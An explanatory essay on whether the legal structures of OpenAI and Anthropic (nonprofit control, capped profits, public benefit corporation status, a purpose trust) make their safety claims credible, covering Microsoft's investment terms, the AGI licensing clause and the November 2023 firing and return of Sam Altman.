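# Capped-profit and nonprofit-controlled AI labs, and whether their structures make their safety claims credible

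## The legal forms and why they might make a safety claim credible

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Both say the technology they sell could do great harm, and both have taken legal forms that few other technology companies use. OpenAI started as a nonprofit, an organisation that may earn money but may not pay profit to owners. It later set up a capped-profit business under the nonprofit, which limited how much investors could make. In October 2025 that business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since its founding in 2021. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic chooses most of its board.

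These arrangements are meant to give someone other than investors the final say when investors want a lab to move faster than is safe. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, compared OpenAI and Anthropic with Google, whose parent Alphabet is an ordinary corporation. All three promise in very similar words to benefit humanity, but Lévesque concludes that all three put financial interest first whenever the two conflict. If that is right, a lab's legal form gives outsiders no reason to believe the lab's safety claims.

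### What outsiders cannot check

A safety claim is a company's public statement about how dangerous its AI is, how well it has safeguarded that AI, or what it will do if the risks grow. A lab might announce that its new model gives no real help to someone trying to build a biological weapon, which very few people outside the lab can test.

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), most outside assessors work from published information and publicly available products. When a lab gives assessors more access, it does so under a private contract, and it can influence when they work, what they examine and what they publish. Readers of a lab's test results often cannot tell under what conditions the lab ran the tests, or whether it softened or omitted bad results. The labs also define what safety means, measure themselves against that definition and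 interpret the results, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, and there is no forum in which they have to justify a safety decision. The same paper credits them with investing more in safety than any law required. Their claims may well be true, but it is hard to tell from outside.

Public evidence only partly shows whether AI companies keep their safety promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises about testing, security and openness, most of which the companies had made in 2023. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no items and gave a point for each item that a company had shown it kept through information published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%. On protecting model weights, the numbers that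 make up a trained model, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero could mean that the company did nothing, or that it has decent security and sensibly keeps the details private. Wang and colleagues could not tell which, because nobody had created a mechanism to monitor the promises when the White House collected them.

A lab benefits when people think it is careful. Hospitals are more likely to buy its chatbot, engineers to work there, and senators to decide that a new law is unnecessary. A careless lab therefore has an incentive to make the same safety claims as a careful one.

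### Hansmann's theory of contract failure

*The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), by the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, is still the leading economic account of why nonprofit businesses exist. Hwang and Lund (2025) restate its argument in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*. Markets serve buyers well when buyers can compare products, bargain over the price and check afterwards whether they got what they paid for. Hansmann used the term "contract failure" for situations where buyers cannot do this. A frail nursing home resident, for example, can do none of these things, and the bill often goes to an insurer who never sees the ward. If the owner cuts the night staff, the resident may never find out, and the owner keeps the savings.

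A nonprofit home could also cut the night staff, but the law bars it from distributing the savings to the people who control it. This rule, the nondistribution constraint, defines a nonprofit and removes one motive to cheat. In effect, the buyer gets a second promise, that all the earnings will go back into the service. Hansmann accepted that managers may waste money when no owners are seeking profit, and that a nonprofit has trouble raising investment because it can't offer a share of the profits. He thought the assurance outweighed these drawbacks only where buyers had difficulty judging quality.

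Safety work at an AI lab is much like night staffing at a nursing home, in that it costs money, customers cannot see it, and they may not notice for a long time if somebody cuts it. Still, the theory fits AI less neatly than it fits nursing homes.

In Hansmann's theory, the person harmed is the buyer. But if a criminal uses a model to shut down a power grid, most of the people who lose power never bought anything from the lab, and the lab's customers might even prefer a less careful product that is cheaper or arrives sooner. Ira Mark Ellman raised a related objection in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* (1982), arguing that contract failure describes donors, not customers. Someone who pays for famine relief abroad, for example, never sees whether the food arrives. The public is more like that donor than a customer, because it relies on the lab to do something out of view for the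 benefit of other people.

Managers also want things other than money. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) argues that nonprofit managers will cheat just as for-profit managers do, because poor work makes their lives easier even if they cannot pocket the savings. In an AI lab, the temptation is more likely to be fame, power, or beating a rival, and a ban on distributing profit removes none of these. The article adds that the nonprofit label cannot signal quality, since an untrustworthy provider can adopt it at least as easily as a trustworthy one.

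Hwang and Lund object instead that nonprofits also do well in markets where Hansmann's theory doesn't explain their success. A foundation owns 99.9% of Mahle, a German maker of car parts, and foundations own IKEA, whose products customers can judge for themselves. Hwang and Lund argue that a purpose can partly replace shareholders by giving managers a direction, motivating staff, and giving outsiders a standard to hold the organisation to. This works only if people find the purpose authentic, which Hwang and Lund think depends on the organisation giving up profit for it. On their account, outsiders can learn more from what a lab has given up than from the name of its legal form.

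### Four legal forms

**The ordinary corporation.** Shareholders elect the directors. Delaware law governs both OpenAI's business and Anthropic, and it requires an ordinary corporation's directors to seek the most long-term value for "stockholders as residual claimants". *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) quotes this phrase from the case law. A residual claim is a right to what is left after the company has paid everyone with a prior claim, such as workers, lenders and suppliers. Directors may look after those other groups, but only as a means to shareholder value. Shareholders can sue directors who breach their duties.

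Directors of an ordinary corporation have room to be cautious. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest, so a board can delay a risky product on the grounds that a disaster would hurt the share price. Directors lose this freedom when the company sells control of itself, because they must then get the best value reasonably available for shareholders. This rule is known as the Revlon duty, after a 1986 case.

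Shareholders who care about a company's social commitments may not do much to protect them either. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, sets out an argument by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. In their account, a bidder offers a good price for a company, planning to raise profits by dropping its social commitments. Each small shareholder knows that one holding will not decide the outcome, feels no responsibility for it and sells. Directors expect this, so they drop the commitments themselves to keep the share price up and the bidder away. Hart and Zingales call the result amoral drift.

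A nonprofit has no shareholders. One that controls a business typically has a self-perpetuating board, whose directors choose their own successors. The directors owe their duties to the organisation's charitable purpose, and as a rule only a fellow director or the state's attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. Hwang and Lund note that attorneys general generally lack the resources and the incentive to watch nonprofits closely. The board is therefore unusually free to put safety first, since no investor can vote it out for doing so, but hardly anyone can make it use that freedom.

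Delaware introduced the **public benefit corporation (PBC)** in 2013. Shareholders elect the directors, as in an ordinary corporation, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires these directors, unlike those of an ordinary corporation, to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. The subchapter doesn't specify how much weight to give each.

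The subchapter that imposes this duty also makes it very hard to enforce. Directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit, so the people whom a lab's model might harm have no claim. Directors can easily satisfy their duty to shareholders and the company. Their decision must be informed, they must have no personal stake in it, and it must not be one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Every two years the company must report on how well it has promoted its public benefit, but only to its shareholders, and the board sets the objectives and the standards of measurement. A company can use its charter or bylaws to require itself to publish the report or seek outside certification, but it doesn't have to.

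Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, if the shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million worth if that is less. The difference matters a great deal for a company the size of a leading AI lab. In a private company worth $100 billion, the shareholders suing would need to hold $2 billion of stock. Once the same company lists its shares, they would need only $2 million, or 0.002% of the company. Listing brings in profit-minded shareholders, but it also lets a fairly modest investor who cares about the mission sue.

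The first written ruling on the duties of PBC directors came only on 29 July 2026. MPower Financing, a PBC short of cash, had taken money from two existing lenders on terms that could raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued the committee of independent directors who had approved the deal. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the court dismissed the case. PBC directors do not have to get the best price when they sell control, because a duty to pursue price alone would contradict their duty to balance three interests. The shareholders had also challenged only the search for better offers, not how the committee weighed the other two interests.

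The ruling gives an AI lab's directors enough protection to turn down the highest bidder because they think that bidder reckless. But it also protects directors who give safety very little weight, provided they inform themselves and have nothing personal to gain. It is also telling that the plaintiffs in this first case were shareholders worried about their money.

Status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) is, by itself, weak evidence for a lab's safety claims. Some scholars think the form adds almost nothing, since the business judgment rule already protects ordinary directors who consider other people's interests. The status is also easy to adopt. Since 2020, an existing company has needed only a simple majority of shareholder votes to become a PBC, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Converting to a Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* (2022), and the subchapter now requires no special vote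 to give the status up. The law firm Weil counted nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs in 2026 that were publicly traded or planned to be.

**The purpose trust.** In an ordinary trust, one person gives property to trustees to manage for named beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees misbehave. In a purpose trust, there are no beneficiaries, and the trustees owe their duties to a purpose instead. The trust has trustees rather than directors, and the document that creates it sets out how they are chosen. Anthropic describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as a purpose trust.

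A trust without beneficiaries needs someone else to hold the trustees to its terms. Under the Delaware statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, that person is an "enforcer". The trust document can name the enforcer, and a court appoints one if it doesn't. The document can also make the enforcer the only person with the right to sue. Unless the document provides otherwise, other people can ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer only if they have an interest in the trust's purpose "other than a general public interest". This condition fits poorly with a trust meant to benefit humanity, because nearly everyone's interest in that purpose is a general public interest.

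The trust's purpose is fairly secure. The Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023) allows it to be changed in only two ways. One is a formal modification, which by default requires every serving enforcer to consent or not object. The other is a court's power to adapt a trust whose purpose has, for example, become unlawful. However, a trust's influence over a company comes from what it holds, such as shares that carry votes for directors, and the company's charter sets what those shares can do.

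### Limits on returns and control of the board

A mission structure can limit what investors earn, and it can stop them from choosing the directors. A company can do either without the other, though people often conflate the two.

A cap on returns can change which plan investors prefer. Suppose an investor's total return is capped at ten times the investment, and the lab has to choose between two plans. The careful plan returns ten times the investment for certain. The reckless plan has an even chance of returning forty times the investment or nothing. Without the cap, the reckless plan returns twenty times the investment on average, so a profit-seeking investor prefers it. With the cap, it returns only five times on average, so the investor prefers the careful plan. But if the careful plan returns double and the reckless one has an even chance of returning eight times or nothing, both stay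 below the cap. The reckless plan then returns four times the investment on average, and the investor prefers it just as they would without a cap. A cap therefore restrains investors only when the possible return exceeds it, and OpenAI's first cap was a hundred times the investment.

Nonprofit control of the board changes who makes decisions but not what investors want. The Carlsberg Foundation controls the Danish brewer, and Hwang and Lund describe many similar cases, which they call enterprise foundations. The businesses often have outside shareholders who can earn unlimited profits but have little say in running the company. Investors could instead accept a cap on profits and keep the right to elect the board, but they could then elect directors willing to raise the cap, so it would last only as long as they accepted it.

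Whoever controls the board may still not control the company. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* mainly argues that AI labs have guarded against the wrong people. The labs weakened shareholders, but gave a stake in future profits to employees with scarce skills and to the large technology companies that supply computing power. These groups can press the board without any votes, because employees can threaten to leave and suppliers can threaten to cut off supply. Even a board that no investor can remove may have to give in.

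### Trust, trustworthiness and costly acts

A lab is trusted if people believe it will do what it says even when doing so is against its interests, and trustworthy if they would be right to believe it. A company can be one without being the other. The word "credible" blurs this distinction. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), for example, calls a commitment credible when other actors believe that whoever made it will follow through, so a skilled liar's commitment can meet that definition. Brundage and colleagues set a higher standard with "justified confidence". Experiments on whether a nonprofit label makes people think better of an organisation measure trust, not whether the organisation deserves it.

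The best evidence that a lab is trustworthy is usually an action that cost it money. If being believed is worth *b* to a lab, and an act costs a careful lab *c* and a careless lab *C*, outsiders can use the act to tell the two apart only if *c* < *b* < *C*. The act must be worth doing for the careful lab and too expensive for the careless one to fake. A public statement costs almost nothing, so both labs make it. A three-month product delay is informative because, although both labs lose the same sales, the careful lab also values the reduced risk, so its net cost is lower.

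As the market grows, a reputation for safety becomes worth more, so a lab has to sacrifice more to make its safety claims credible. A ten-million-dollar safety grant proves little if a good reputation brings in billions. Outsiders also need to know why the lab made the sacrifice. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports that several labs have held back or restricted products after internal tests. This is better evidence than any mission statement, but a product can also be late because it does not work yet, and the public mostly hears the reason from the lab.

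A lab's actions are also evidence about the people in charge at the time, who may later leave or face larger temptations. A legal structure is supposed to outlast those people. Adopting one can also be a sacrifice, if founders or investors give up power that they would like to keep and cannot easily take back. Three questions identify the details, beyond a lab's legal form, that determine whether they have done so.

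1. **Who holds power over safety decisions?** The people who matter most here are mission guardians, meaning directors or trustees whom investors do not appoint and who may put the mission ahead of returns. It makes a difference whether they can stop a product launch themselves, or can only choose the directors who choose the executive who could stop it.
2. **What does using that power cost?** The guardians' decision might drive away staff, investors or a supplier that the lab cannot do without. If it would wreck the company, the guardians will hesitate to take it, and everyone who deals with them knows that.
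3. **Who can take the power away?** It may be shareholders, through a failsafe, a rule that lets a large enough majority change or end the guardians' powers. It may also be a court, an attorney general or the founders. Guardians who can lose their powers the first time they use them against investors give the public very little to rely on.

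## OpenAI's capped-profit company, 2019 to 2025

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its backers included Elon Musk, whose donations later led to a lawsuit. Together they pledged $1 billion. According to The Economist's *Non-profit motives* (2023), OpenAI claims that only about $130 million of it arrived.

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles that its investors would later have to accept. The Charter gives OpenAI's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also states that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully on someone else's behalf, but humanity cannot sue to enforce this one.

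### Why the nonprofit took investors

Donations could not pay for the computing power OpenAI wanted. In June 2017 Musk asked Microsoft for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia chips, so OpenAI could train a system to beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2. A Microsoft executive told Satya Nadella, the company's chief executive, that the cost made the deal "a non-starter", according to court filings that GeekWire reviewed. OpenAI went to Google instead.

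In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff over the following years. It knew of no legal form that would let it raise that much and still serve its mission, so it designed one. It created a for-profit "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, and moved most of its roughly 100 staff there. Investors would get a return up to a limit, and employees would get something like the equity that start-ups offer. Any returns above the limits would belong to the nonprofit.

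At that point OpenAI said it could build the most value by working only on new AI technology, "not commercial products". It hoped to work out how to produce a return only after it had created safe AGI.

### Who controlled the company

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, a business in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners put in money or work and share the profits. The nonprofit was the general partner, and the investors and employees were limited partners.

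OpenAI later added more companies to the chain. *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (Crouse, 2025) describes the structure as of September 2025. The board of directors ran the nonprofit, which wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC and through it controlled the operating business, by then named OpenAI Global, LLC. The nonprofit, employees and investors had stakes in a holding company that owned most of the operating business, and Microsoft had a minority interest in the operating business's profits. An investor could be entitled to a large part of OpenAI's profits and still have no vote on who sat on the board.

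Each investor signed an agreement that OpenAI's obligation to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The warning appeared in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork. In the operating agreement, OpenAI also advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. After signing these terms, an investor who sued because the board had delayed a product would have had a weak case.

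The board also had a conflict-of-interest rule. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the business, and only directors without a stake could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The rule mattered because some directors had financial ties to the company. In 2019 Reid Hoffman sat on the board while his charitable foundation was an investor. The chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, was also a director, and messages between executives suggest that he had vested shares worth about $4 billion by November 2023 (Heath, 2026, *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*). The published account of the rule leaves out who decides whether interests conflict. A product's launch date, for instance, affects both revenue and safety, but a board could easily treat it as routine business.

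Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in July 2019, had a veto over certain major decisions, a power the March announcement had not mentioned. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 listed "Major Decisions" that needed approval from limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money. They included changes to the structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. GeekWire reports that Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total, enough to block any of these decisions.

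This veto meant that the nonprofit's directors could no longer restructure the company on their own, even to serve the mission, though it did not let Microsoft appoint a director or order a product launch.

### How the cap divided the money

OpenAI gave its nonprofit the residual claim, the right to whatever is left after everyone else is paid, which shareholders hold in an ordinary company. OpenAI's investors were a little like lenders because their maximum return was fixed in advance, but the first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, while lenders usually earn a few per cent a year.

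Suppose an investor puts in $10 million under that cap and holds a claim to 1% of the value the company eventually pays out. The investor receives that 1%, up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit receives anything above that.

If the company pays out $50 billion in all, the claim is worth $500 million. The investor keeps all of it, fifty times the original stake, and the nonprofit gets nothing from this claim. At $100 billion, the claim is worth $1 billion, and the investor still keeps everything. The cap applies only above that point. If the company pays out $300 billion, the claim is worth $3 billion, of which the investor receives $1 billion and the nonprofit $2 billion.

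The University of Michigan invested $20 million in OpenAI before ChatGPT existed, and court documents give its stake a "target redemption" value of $2 billion. That is exactly 100 times the investment, so it may be the cap on the university's return, although The Next Web reported it as the stake's current value.

### What later investors were promised

The hundredfold cap is the only one OpenAI announced. In 2019, OpenAI said that each investor would negotiate a cap in advance and that it expected later caps to be lower, because later investors would take less risk. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* collects the little that came out afterwards, including a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the cap was in "single digits" by 2021.

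Microsoft's caps became public through Musk's lawsuit. A filing by Musk's lawyers, which Heath quotes, gives a multiple for each of its three investments.

| Year | Microsoft invested | Cap | Most it could receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | 20 times | $20 billion |
| 2021 | $2 billion | 6 times | $12 billion |
| 2023 | $10 billion | 6 times at first | $60 billion |
| Total | $13 billion | | $92 billion |

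The filing comes from a party trying to win its case, but other evidence supports the total. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion, a figure disclosed in court and reported in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). According to the filing, Microsoft had asked OpenAI to leave the twentyfold cap out of its public announcement, and OpenAI agreed.

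For *Who's getting the better deal in Microsoft's $10 billion tie-up with ChatGPT*, Kahn (2023) saw documents that set out the order of payment. Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion, then 49% until it had earned $92 billion, after which its shares would go to the nonprofit. Kahn adds the $92 billion to the $13 billion, for a total of $105 billion, but the multiples in the filing suggest that the $92 billion already includes the $13 billion. The companies never published the contract, so the difference remains unexplained.

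Fortune (2023), citing Semafor, reported that during the 49% stage other investors would take another 49% of the profit and the nonprofit 2%. Venture capital firms buying shares at the time could make up to $150 billion, according to Mathews and Kahn (2023) in *Inside the structure of OpenAI's looming new investment from Microsoft and VCs*. Musk's lawyers put the total for all outside investors at $261 billion, and wrote that the nonprofit's share would stay at 2% until those investors had received that amount. The nonprofit would end up with most of the money only if OpenAI created far more value than it owed to investors and staff, and in 2019 OpenAI had expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than that.

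The caps were also due to rise. *Non-profit motives* reports a rule change that would raise the hundredfold cap by 20% a year from 2025, and the filing describes a 20% annual increase in Microsoft's cap under the 2023 agreement. OpenAI did not publish either term. If the increases compound, a cap of 100 times becomes nearly 250 times after five increases and more than 600 times after ten. The investor with the $3 billion claim would receive about $2.5 billion after five increases, and the nonprofit about $500 million instead of $2 billion. If the company grew by less than 20% a year, its investors would get further from the cap every year.

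A rising cap rewards investors for being patient. But OpenAI had presented the cap as a promise about who would own the value of AGI, and it then agreed to loosen that promise in contracts the public could not read. It had allowed for such changes in its 2019 announcement, where it said it might change the structure "as the world changes".

### The promise to help a safer rival

OpenAI also worried in its Charter that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

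In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with a competing project that was safe enough, shared its values and was close enough to success, even if that meant "reduced or zero payouts" to investors. Few companies have made such a promise, and this one was unusually specific for a public statement. But OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival met the conditions, and a lab that believes it is the most careful in the field will rarely find one that does. OpenAI also left the details to "case-by-case agreements", so outsiders could not point to a date on which it had to stop competing.

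After Microsoft invested, major decisions, including a merger, also needed its approval, so Microsoft would have had to decide whether to write off its own investment. OpenAI could perhaps have helped a rival without merging, but the nonprofit could no longer keep the promise in full without Microsoft's consent.

It is unclear whether the promise still holds. OpenAI published new principles in April 2026 that omit it, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside for a safer project. But the Charter on OpenAI's website still includes the promise.

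### The AGI clause in Microsoft's licence

The second link to AGI was in the contract with Microsoft. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. VentureBeat reported that the nonprofit's board, which then had six members, would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and that the new system would then fall outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from 2019 to its apparent end.

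Formally, this was the strongest power the nonprofit had over an investor. A majority of a small board could, without anyone else's approval, withhold OpenAI's most valuable and perhaps most dangerous product from Microsoft, which had paid for much of it. Using the power would have been very risky for OpenAI, because Microsoft also supplied the computing it ran on.

The clause also gave both sides a reason to argue about what counted as AGI. OpenAI could improve its bargaining position by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft feared that it would, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft stood to gain if OpenAI never declared AGI. The Charter's definition was little help, because people can disagree for years about whether a system outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work".

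In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft privately agreed on a definition of AGI that was easier to measure, according to a December 2024 report by The Information, a technology news site, that Willison quotes. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. The report was based on documents that OpenAI had given to investors.

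In OpenAI's public account, the board could end Microsoft's access whenever it judged that a system met the Charter's definition of AGI, whether or not investors had made any money. Under the private definition, a system that could do most human jobs would not count as AGI until it could also earn enough to pay the early investors in full. Anyone who relied on the public account would therefore have overestimated the board's power to end Microsoft's access.

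The companies revised the clause in October 2025, alongside OpenAI's restructuring. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and cover models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. A verified declaration would end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft, and Microsoft's exclusive rights would last only until AGI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that the announcement did not define AGI for the panel or explain how the panel would work.

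After this revision, the board could no longer keep an AGI system from Microsoft before 2032. Its remaining power mostly concerned money and exclusivity, and it needed outside experts to agree before using that power.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contract's definition of AGI had not changed. Two months later they signed new terms. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but other companies can now have one too. OpenAI will keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a total limit and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and The Decoder both concluded that the AGI clause was gone, and the wording supports them, though the contract is still private. The end of the clause removed a commercial motive to declare AGI, but also the only term in the deal that would have cut off a major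 investor because a system had become too powerful.

### Whether the cap slowed anyone down

OpenAI made two arguments for the cap. The first was that if AGI replaced a large part of human work, its owners could collect a sizeable fraction of the world's income, and a cap would send most of that to OpenAI's nonprofit, which had a duty to everyone. The second, made in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, was that without a cap OpenAI might be tempted to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

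The sharing argument is reasonable, at least for the original terms, because investors who thought OpenAI was likely to reach AGI quickly were giving up something valuable. Kahn thought that Microsoft would have settled "far too cheaply" if that had happened. It would have collected its $105 billion and then owned no part of one of the most powerful technologies in history.

Most investors probably did not expect to reach the cap, and so expected to lose almost nothing to it. *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (Irpan, 2020), an early blog post, put a hundredfold return in the range of what people make by investing early in a big success. When OpenAI announced the structure, TechCrunch reported worries that it would end up no different from any other AI start-up. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, took much the same view in July 2019, privately telling colleagues that the cap was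 larger than 90% of public companies and was not "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". GeekWire notes that Musk's side chose which documents to file, but Hood was advising on whether to invest $1 billion and had no reason to play down a limit that would have cost Microsoft money.

Hood also noticed that the cap did not apply to Microsoft's sales of Azure cloud computing to OpenAI, which would earn Microsoft far more than the investment if OpenAI succeeded. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. That is more than two and a half times the $92 billion limit, though the $250 billion is revenue rather than profit.

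The safety argument is weaker, because OpenAI was far below its caps for most of this period. Kahn estimated in 2023 that Microsoft would need about a decade to reach its cap, on assumptions Kahn called "hugely optimistic". Until then, Microsoft would gain from each extra dollar of profit just as an ordinary shareholder would.

A fixed cap can even increase the pressure to move quickly. An investor who is sure to reach a hundredfold cap cannot earn more by making the company more valuable, but can still gain by being paid sooner. A hundredfold return is about 58% a year if it takes ten years and about 151% a year if it takes five. The 20% annual increase in the cap would have reduced this pressure, since waiting would have raised the final payment, but the extra money would have come from what was meant for the nonprofit.

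Under the caps, OpenAI soon began selling products. Musk's lawyers wrote that Microsoft's board had approved a $2 billion investment in 2019, but that Microsoft invested only half, hoping the smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize". Former employees told Kahn that this first investment did push OpenAI towards products. In February 2021 Altman wrote to Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". In 2022 he told staff that OpenAI had to reach $100 million in revenue to secure Microsoft's next investment, according to testimony by Mira Murati, a senior executive at the time. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and began charging $20 a month for a better version in February 2023.

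This shows that the investors had influence because OpenAI needed the next round of money, and capping their eventual profits did nothing to reduce that need. It doesn't prove that OpenAI released anything unsafe, or that a lab without a cap would have behaved the same way. The nonprofit's board still had the authority to slow the company down, and it tested that authority in November 2023 by firing Altman.

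Altman later argued that the cap made sense when one lab seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not with many strong competitors. OpenAI replaced the capped claims with ordinary stock in October 2025, just as the caps might have begun to matter. Figures in OpenAI's *Our structure* imply that the business was then worth about $500 billion. At that value, an undiluted 1% claim bought for $10 million in the first round would have been worth $5 billion, and under the original cap, $4 billion of that would have gone to the nonprofit.

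## The firing and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

In November 2023, six people sat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Three worked for the company: Altman, Sutskever, and Greg Brockman, who was OpenAI's president and the board's chairman. The other three were outsiders with no shares in OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology.

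Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. According to his October 2025 testimony in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left in quick succession, for unrelated reasons, and a majority against Altman became possible.

The outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people they mentioned, and as far as he knew, no other director did either.

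### Five days

The board voted to fire Altman on Thursday 16 November, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. The next day, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the board to do its job. The announcement gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman. It expected him to stay at the company, but he quit. According to Courthouse News, Nadella later testified that he had known nothing about the firing beforehand.

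That weekend the remaining directors spoke to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would run the combined company. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea, but that the other directors were much more open to it and Toner seemed the most supportive. Toner publicly called this false and denied having set up the call, according to the Marketing AI Institute. The talks ended almost at once over what Sutskever called practical obstacles. Microsoft could have vetoed a merger anyway under the 2019 terms.

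On Sunday Altman was back at OpenAI's headquarters, but the board refused to reinstate him and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Microsoft promised jobs in a new research subsidiary to Altman, Brockman and anyone at OpenAI who wanted to join them.

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They demanded that every director resign and that Altman and Brockman return. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman four days earlier, signed too. Venture capital investors looked into suing the board, although OpenAI's investors had signed terms that put the mission ahead of their money.

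Late on Tuesday the board gave in and agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a software executive who became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat, which it later gave up because of antitrust concerns. Altman told staff that OpenAI had lost no employees or customers.

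The old directors got two concessions in return. Altman and Brockman went back to their jobs but not to the board, and the new board promised an independent review of what had happened.

### The outside review

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review, interviewing dozens of people and going through more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings but not the report itself.

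WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust had led to the firing, and that the board's public statement had accurately described its reasons. The firm concluded that the directors had not fired Altman because of worries about safety, security, OpenAI's finances or how fast it was developing AI. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had moved quickly and had not warned important partners, made a full inquiry or let Altman respond. They had expected the firing to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Taylor told reporters that the board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

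Taylor and Summers oversaw the review, and both had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, so it was less independent than it might have been. Sutskever, who had no obvious reason to protect them, testified that he knew of nothing that cast doubt on their independence. But outsiders do not have the full report, so they cannot see how WilmerHale distinguished a loss of trust from a concern about safety.

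After the review, the new board gave Altman back his seat and added three directors with backgrounds in large companies and foundations. It also set up a whistleblower hotline.

### What the former directors said under oath

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in spring 2026, and the jury heard from several of the people who removed Altman. The judge then dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

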